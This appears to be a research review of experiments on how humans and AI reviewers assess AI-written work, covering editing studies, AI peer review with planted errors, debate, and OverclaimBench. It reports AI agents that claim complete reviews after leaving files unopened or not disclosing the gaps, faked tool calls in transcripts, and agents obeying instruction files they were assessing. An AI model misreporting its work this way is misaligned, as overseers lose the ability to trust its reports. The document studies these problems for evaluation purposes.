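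The researchers picked one of each editor's abstracts at random and paid the editor a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. The 159 reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original and didn't know whether the editor had started from human or AI text.

When editors didn't know the source, they changed an average of 310 characters in human abstracts and 245 in AI abstracts. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less. In Atlassian's trial, by contrast, polished text was slower to read. This may be because Atlassian's polish turned plain notes into business prose, while the human abstracts here were already dense academic writing.

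The editors changed the AI abstracts less, but those abstracts may have needed less work than the human ones. Reviewers accepted 73% of the edited human abstracts and 71% of the edited AI abstracts, a difference that chance easily explains. Hazra and colleagues planted no flaws, and the two abstracts of each paper were different texts, so their experiment can show that people edit AI writing less but not that they miss more errors in it.

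Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a later analysis of the same data. They examined keystroke records from 869 editing sessions and scored the abstracts on automatic measures of style. The AI abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones but were less coherent, meaning that new information was introduced and connected across sentences less well. Editors made about 300 individual edits per session, but the gap in coherence remained.

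So the AI text was weakest in the links between sentences, and the editors didn't fix this. That is suggestive, because reasoning often fails in such links too. But the coherence score is based on features such as whether neighbouring sentences keep to the same topic, and an invalid argument can do well on those.

### Longer and more confident explanations

Other experiments use short questions with known answers, which makes it easier to keep the content fixed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions, each with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions came from a test of academic knowledge and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

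In the main experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine styles. Each answer was worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People trusted confident answers more than hesitant ones, and longer explanations more than shorter ones.

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' own internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78.

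The researchers varied tone and length by giving the model different instructions, which also changed its arguments. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer is their velocity. In the short, confident version, the model said that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false because momentum is conserved, not velocity. In the long, hesitant version, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Part of the apparent effect of tone could therefore be a response to better or worse reasons.

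Most participants also had little relevant knowledge, so they resemble a client reading a technical report more than a specialist reviewing one. On the multiple-choice questions, they followed the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer to the same questions was right 39% of the time.

Later trials disagree about how much explanations matter. In a preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones, and that inconsistencies within an explanation can reduce reliance on wrong answers. But in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered people's confidence without making their answers more accurate.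 Its participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of explanations on people's confidence in their decisions. They rated it 5.8 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.7 or 5.8 with one of two kinds of explanation. Their stated reliance on the AI didn't differ either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) comes close to a pure test of polish, since the AI expanded and reformatted the posts but left most of their content intact. Readers trusted the AI-altered and human-written posts equally. A pilot with 20 people had suggested higher ratings for the AI versions, but the larger study didn't find them.

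These null results come from asking people how much they trust or rely on something, which may not match what they do. In the LinkedIn study, 96% of participants said they judged posts by content and 26% by length, but length influenced people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The LinkedIn posts also contained no planted errors, so equal trust in both versions doesn't mean readers would have caught the same number of mistakes in each.

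Psychologists studied similar effects long before language models, but only some of their findings have replicated. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. The related finding that repeated statements seem truer has held up in many experiments. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings made them more satisfying to laypeople and students but not to experts. Other researchers have replicated this for text, but Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments in 2013 and found little evidence that pictures of brains are persuasive in themselves. The idea with the weakest support is that difficult text makes people think harder. In 2007, Alter and colleagues found that people solved more trick questions when the font was hard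 to read, but Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies in 2015 and found no effect. This is a reason to doubt Atlassian's starting hypothesis that rough edges in a draft prompt a more careful review.

### Wrong recommendations that read better

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026) reports a well-known 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Access to GPT-4 raised the rated quality of their work by about 32%.

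The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. The spreadsheet of sales data seemed complete, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

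| Group | Right recommendation | Average rating of the argument (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting materials | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The graders were business students and consultants from the same firm. They rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was the right choice. This put them in much the same position as a manager who reads a recommendation but doesn't redo the analysis.

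AI raised the ratings of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Without AI, right recommendations averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. After adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that AI added 1.4 to 1.8 points to wrong recommendations. That puts them at roughly 7, about a point above right recommendations written without AI. A grader who accepted the best-argued recommendations would often have accepted wrong ones.

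These estimates are rough, because only about 20 consultants in the group without AI got the answer wrong. Those consultants are also unlikely to be typical of the ones who went wrong with AI, many of whom would presumably have found the right answer on their own. The experiment randomised access to AI, not the polish of the recommendations, so the recommendations also differed in substance, and nobody asked the graders to look for errors. It still shows that rated coherence and correctness can move in opposite directions on the same task. The fall in accuracy is dated, because the researchers built the case around the weaknesses of a model from spring 2023.

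### Whether experience protects reviewers

In Atlassian's trial, polish made no meaningful difference to flaw detection among managers or people over 45, but detection fell steeply among entry-level staff and people under 30. Managers tend to be older, so the age and seniority differences may reflect the same effect. They may also be partly due to small groups, in which real effects are easy to miss. If 100 people over 45 had read each version, even a drop from 50% to 39% could have been due to chance. Atlassian doesn't report the sizes of these groups.

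Hazra and colleagues found a similar split, in which editors with a bachelor's or master's degree changed AI abstracts less than human ones, while those with a doctorate changed them more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that less experienced writers mistake fluency for quality. But more editing doesn't necessarily improve a text. Da Silva and colleagues found that people's changes improved the weakest passages and made the strongest ones worse, though some of that pattern would arise by chance, since extreme scores tend to move towards the average.

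Other results are less reassuring about experience. The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment were working in their own field and had financial incentives to do well, but they still did worse with AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard D3, 2026) attributes this to over-reliance, because the consultants tended to trust the AI's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. Consultants with longer tenure were about 12 percentage points more likely to be right, but this figure averages over everyone, including those without AI, so it doesn't show that experience reduced the harm.

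In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than others at judging the AI's answers. Few of them were specialists, so the experiments tested self-confidence more than expertise.

Differences between the flaws may explain much of the disagreement. A manager who has seen several internal websites fail knows that a proposal should include a plan for getting people to use the site, and can look for one however well the text is written. The consultants' answer depended on details in the interview notes, and knowing the industry couldn't replace reading them. If this is right, experience mostly protects reviewers against familiar kinds of error. No trial has tested this by giving the same experts both kinds of flaw.

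### Time pressure and incentives

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments on how people use an AI's advice under different conditions. The 1,372 participants attempted puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a wrong one that sounded confident (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

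PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people given faulty chatbot advice solved only about 31% of the puzzles. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong. In an experiment with 485 people, half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Another experiment offered payment for each right answer and immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice reduced accuracy under all of these conditions. People who enjoy demanding thinking, and those who scored higher on fluid intelligence, resisted the faulty advice better.

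The chatbot was wrong by design and gave every answer in the same confident tone, so these experiments measure trust in AI advice rather than the effect of polish. They suggest that haste isn't the main reason people accept wrong answers. Atlassian's result suggests the same, since readers of the polished draft took longer and flagged less. The consultants who used AI worked faster and made more mistakes, but they chose their own pace, so their speed may be a result of relying on the AI rather than the cause of the errors.

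However, a puzzle takes seconds to check, while a long report can take hours. None of these trials assigned reviewers different amounts of time to check a long document, though that comparison would matter most to an organisation deciding how much review to pay for.

### Warnings and disclosure

An "Early Draft" label takes no effort to add, but it suits only actual drafts. It may also lose its effect once every document has one, and Atlassian tested it only once. A notice that AI wrote the text would apply to more documents, and the abstract experiment tested something similar.

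Telling editors that an abstract came from AI didn't lead to closer editing. They changed an average of 211 characters when they knew and 245 when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that disclosure led to more extensive edits of AI text, but by their own averages editors changed less when they knew. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts whose editors knew the source and 71% of the others, and chance could explain that difference too.

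Da Silva and colleagues found that disclosure changed how editors with at least a master's degree revised AI abstracts. When these editors knew the source, the share of restructuring among their edits fell by 16 percentage points, and that of simple substitutions rose by 19. The AI abstracts were weakest in overall coherence, so disclosure shifted these editors away from the kind of edit that could have improved it.

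The consultants who were trained in prompting GPT-4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest ratings for their arguments. The difference in accuracy between the two AI groups is only weak evidence that the training lowered accuracy (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that it raised it. The training covered how to get good output from GPT-4, which is a different skill from checking that output.

A more promising approach is to make the AI's tone match how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal probability. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A reviewer can instead reject a doubtful answer or pass it to a specialist, so the method could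 be more useful in review than this result suggests.

Showing uncertainty doesn't always have that benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no uncertainty information rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. Confidence fell to 4.09 when people saw uncertainty for the AI's output as a whole, and to 3.96 when they saw it for relations within the output. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made no significant difference. Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Reviewers who respond to warnings this way would reject more good work as well as more bad work.

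## Experiments on AI reviewers and AI critics

Organisations that can't find enough careful human reviewers can use AI systems in two roles. An AI judge decides on its own whether to accept a piece of work. An AI critic points out possible flaws to a person, who then decides. If a judge misses a flaw, the work passes, but a person working with a critic may still notice a flaw the critic missed. A false alarm, an objection to something that is fine, can lead a judge to reject good work. A critic's false alarm takes up the person's time and may convince them of a flaw that isn't there.

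### Planted flaws in scientific papers

Most recent tests of AI judges use scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis needed and the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

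The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, one paper had stated that its authors reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Litvak deleted this statement and the preregistration details, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned the possibility of unreported measures. A careful reviewer would ask about them, because researchers who try many measures and report only the successful ones can get an impressive result by chance.

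Litvak didn't count false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so most of the comments must have been about something other than the planted errors. Some probably identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors, so a system may score high partly because it objects to more things.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers detected errors and how often they raised false alarms. The team planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, the content of cited papers, or general matters such as a conflict between methods and results. They ranged from subtle (a slightly misquoted value) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Three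 AI models voted on whether each review had found each error, and a person checked these verdicts for one paper.

Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with a 978-line prompt that explained what to check. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, did the same.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long prompt |
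|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The researchers' own tool, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. It combines models from three developers and always downloads the cited papers. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on citation errors in machine learning, where the models were apparently more familiar with the literature.

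Two small open models built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, which evidently taught it to write like a reviewer but not to find errors.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to unaltered copies of the papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. These are percentages of objections, so they don't show how often an AI judge would reject a sound paper.

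*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones. The system examined each paper in five specialised stages, wrote a review, then criticised and revised it. In a separate test, it found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt.

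Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower detection rates with two older open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alharbi planted 145 numeric, logical and figure-related errors in 55 conference submissions, leaving evidence in each paper that contradicted them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check claims. Without that instruction, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising.

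Both models also gave generous scores. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 out of 10 for clearly rejected papers to 6.8 for clearly accepted ones, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Showing the models the figures raised their scores and lowered the share of errors they caught. When the models saw no figures, half of their reviews described them anyway.

### Problems that people had raised

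Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, used problems from ordinary work instead of planted flaws. They studied instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No compiler or test can detect errors in these files, so review is the only check. Of 2,870 proposed changes that affected these files, 71.9% received no substantive comment on the file.

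Three coding agents then reviewed 446 of the changes, on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns. Each agent had access to the whole project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. None raised any of the 38 concerns about invented content.

Sometimes an agent endorsed the flaw. One instruction file mentioned an old folder that didn't exist, and a human reviewer had objected to this. OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points.

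These figures measure agreement with earlier human reviewers, not accuracy. An agent got no credit for finding a valid problem that people had missed, and some of the human concerns were about whether a rule was desirable at all. But the missed concerns weren't trivial. Where the outcome was known, developers acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those the agents caught.

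Yang, He and Zhou conclude that the task, rather than any one model, sets the limit. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the agents used their standard review commands. About a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters and did not address the instructions. The agents might do much better with a prompt that lists the problems people typically find in such files, given how much the long prompt helped in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues.

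### Why the detection rates differ

The prompt explains part of the difference. Given the one-sentence request, Claude Code just read each astrophysics paper and replied, while given the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations. When a prompt names the kinds of error the researchers planted, the test shows what a model can do with a good checklist, but overstates what the model will find when nobody knows what kind of error to expect.

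Whether a reviewer catches a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. A reviewer can find a local contradiction, such as two different values for one result, by comparing two passages, but has to know what should be there to notice missing work. In the instruction files, people most often complained that something was missing, and the best agent raised only 27 of 648 such concerns. The missing adoption plan in Atlassian's proposal was also this kind of flaw.

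An overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of contradictions and 10% of omissions. If omissions make up a tenth of all errors and contradictions the rest, it catches 73% overall, but if omissions make up seven tenths, it catches 31%. As Litvak points out, nobody knows the mix in real papers.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the rest of the paper still fits the original claim. An author who makes a natural mistake usually believes it and writes the abstract, results and conclusion to match. The coding agent in the database case did much the same. These papers also hadn't been optimised to get past an AI reviewer. Wang's training experiments showed how quickly a judge's false acceptance rate can rise under that kind of optimisation.

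### Choosing between research proposals

Some reviews require a judgement about which work is better, rather than a search for a specific error. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. At first, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, which is about chance.

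The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

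The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most other models were near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on those tests doesn't seem to have carried over to this task.

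Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but it must have got most of the other 18 wrong. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. These models apparently rate a proposal highly when it neatly answers a request, even if experts doubt that the research is worth doing.

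The labels are opinions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered view.

### AI critics and human judges

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people AI-written critiques alongside summaries of texts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws than they found on their own.

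McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained an AI critic on AI-written programs into which programmers had inserted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

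In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from the same reading collection as Wen and colleagues. Only the AI debaters could read the story, and they quoted from it to the judges. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, up from 48%.

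The researchers optimised the debaters only for persuasiveness, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where evaluators became worse at judging answers. One plausible reason for the opposite results is that a debater has an opponent who can expose a misleading quotation, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

An earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) better isolates the value of that opponent. It had people argue about such questions, either in debates or as single advisers who defended the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser. These trials don't give a separate false alarm rate, because a judge who rejects the right answer must accept the wrong one.

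Debate may help less when the judge already has all the information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, the results of that comparison were mixed.

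More recent trials with people use less artificial questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants were 4% to 10% more accurate with AI debate than with a single AI adviser.

The AAAI-26 trial gave thousands of reviewers an AI critic in their normal work, but it measured opinions rather than the accuracy of the reviewers' decisions. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and more senior committee members. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to contain technical errors of their own and to exaggerate minor issues.

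Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey can't show whether this was because the AI's valid points were seldom important or because reviewers gave them too little weight. People who chose to answer may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

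### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A judge can correctly reject flawed work but cite a flaw that doesn't exist. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of critiques and debate score only the verdict, not whether the judge identified the true flaw. They built five collections of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with the errors marked by experts.

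Verdicts alone can be misleading, because a judge can correctly reject a solution for a flaw it imagined. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of flawed solutions and 30% of sound ones, the sound ones always for imaginary flaws. Assume that it imagines flaws just as often in flawed solutions, whether or not it also finds the real one. If d is the share of real flaws it finds, then 1 − (1 − d)(1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so d is about 57%. This means that in about 13 of every 70 correct rejections, the judge hasn't found the real flaw, and an author who revised the work in response would fix the wrong thing.

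Debate training could also reward false arguments, because a debater who defends the right answer with a false argument still wins if the judge believes it. Recchia and colleagues expect this to happen more often on difficult questions, where the true reason may be harder to explain than a simple but wrong one.

In Litvak's test, a reviewer who rejected all ten papers without reading them would have been right every time. Planted-flaw tests mostly avoid this problem because they require a reviewer to name the flaw. Alharbi, for instance, counted an error as caught only if the review correctly described where it was and what was wrong.

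An AI critic may find a real flaw but leave it out of its final review. One stage of the AI review system at AAAI-26 checked a paper's significance, including how it related to earlier work. This stage found 53% of the planted flaws of that kind, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

### Shared blind spots

AI systems now often review work that AI systems wrote. Yang, He and Zhou could identify who wrote and who reviewed 2,675 changes. Of these, 417 had both an AI author and an AI reviewer, and 148 of those had no human reviewer. An AI reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge as the author may accept an error for the same reason the author made it.

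Litvak found that combining different models helps more than running one model repeatedly. Running the same model three times turned up no further errors, while pooling the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. But the 11 systems tested still tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, and all errors had been equally hard, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven errors.

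This overlap doesn't necessarily come from similar training, since all seven were omissions, which may be difficult for any reviewer, including a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing many models' answers to test questions. On one collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

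Models may share preferences as well as errors. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose the next step for a research project. The models chose the human authors' direction 45.0% to 67.5% of the time, and several models also shared some other preferences. The human authors' choices weren't necessarily better, so this is only slight evidence of a shared blind spot.

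In an example from Yang, He and Zhou, Codex and Claude Code both objected that an instruction file named Java 21 as the latest version with long-term support, and said the latest was Java 25. The researchers treat this as two model families inventing the same fact. But Java 25 did become a long-term-support version in September 2025, so the agents may have applied current knowledge to an older file. Neither agreement between two AI reviewers nor disagreement with a human reviewer shows whether the AI reviewers are right.

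Instruction files are also hard to review because an agent may load the file it is reviewing as instructions for itself. In several cases, agents obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess. Something similar may happen when an AI reviewer relies on the author's account of the work. Greenblatt reports that misleading write-ups convinced some AI reviewers.

Planted flaws are a poor test of shared blind spots. A model that inserts an error on request can identify what is wrong with it, which isn't true of most mistakes it makes by itself. A better experiment would collect models' natural mistakes and compare how often each one is missed by the model that made it, other models from the same developer, and models from different developers.

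## Tests that compare an AI agent's report with what it did

A reviewer who can't judge an agent's argument can often still check what the agent did. If an agent reports that it read a file or ran a test, the reviewer can look for that action in the transcript. Whether a report claims more than the agent did doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work, so the check works even on tasks without an answer key. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to know what a perfect code review would include to see that the agent never opened half of the code.

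The check covers only claims about actions. A transcript can show whether the agent read all 240 proofs, but not whether the proofs are correct. The transcript must also be complete and safe from tampering by the agent, which isn't guaranteed. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

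### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench (September 2026) from five file-review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief (519 documents), vet mathematical proofs (240 files), audit the security of a billing service (100), review an infrastructure configuration (100), and decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221). Each collection fit in the context window of all eight proprietary models, so limited context doesn't explain unread files. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to state how they had scoped the review.

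Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, a program identified lines that occur in only one file of the collection, and counted a file as touched if even one of its unique lines reached the agent. This rule is very lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of those could count as misleading under it.

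Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these runs, the agent explicitly claimed in its report to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that it had left files untouched. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together, they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

| Model (100 runs each) | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
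|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |

The misleading rate across all twelve models ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 had almost the same rate, but Fable 5 mostly made false claims, while Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention the gap.

Some claims were false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had done so, but it never opened 85 of them. In contrast, Opus 5 was honest about an incomplete proof review. It listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling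 you".

Each task contained between one and four planted flaws. Agents missed 58.2% of the flaws in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, though their users then knew that the review was incomplete. These figures combine all five tasks. Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the flaws were also harder to find, so the comparison partly reflects differences between tasks.

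Agents mostly missed flaws because they hadn't read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the flaws when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. But an agent can read a line without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one flawed proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, said that every step had a justification, and approved the proof. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. These runs would pass a test of whether the agent opened the file.

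### Does delegation help?

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which do the work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in some reviews and prohibiting them in others. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted flaws reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

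Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The two percentages describe different sets of reviews, though. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the remaining ones may have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. Out of all 600 reviews in each condition, misleading reports fell from 276 (46%) to 183 (30.5%) with delegation, even though an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning.

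### The AI judge behind the figures

A program recorded which files each agent touched, but an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether the agent admitted in its report that it had left files untouched, didn't mention it, or claimed a complete review. The judge saw the finished work and the list of untouched files, but not the transcript. The same model was used separately to decide which planted flaws each report identified.

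To test the first judgement, Smyth and colleagues had the model classify each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed completeness or only failed to disclose the gap. The overall misleading rate barely changed. However, this only tests consistency, and a judge that always misreads a certain kind of sentence would pass. The judge also comes from the same developer as three of the tested models, including the one with the lowest misleading rate, and may favour them. The task design could bias the results in the opposite direction, because the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

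The bigger limit on the results is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore describes long, tedious reviews, not agents' work in general. Records of real coding sessions are a better source for a general estimate.

### What developers report about their own models

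Developers publish some of their own honesty tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test whose results look very different from OverclaimBench's. Anthropic gave models transcripts of coding work with visible problems, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the problems unprompted.

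According to the card, earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other models tested. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's analysis of the card, gives the rates as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 51.9% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, but a misleading report in 75% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Both results can be right because the tests pose different problems. To report a failing test, the model only has to mention the error message in the transcript. An unopened file leaves no such message, so the agent has to compare the list of files with what it read. AI reviewers of scientific papers similarly caught contradictions but missed omissions.

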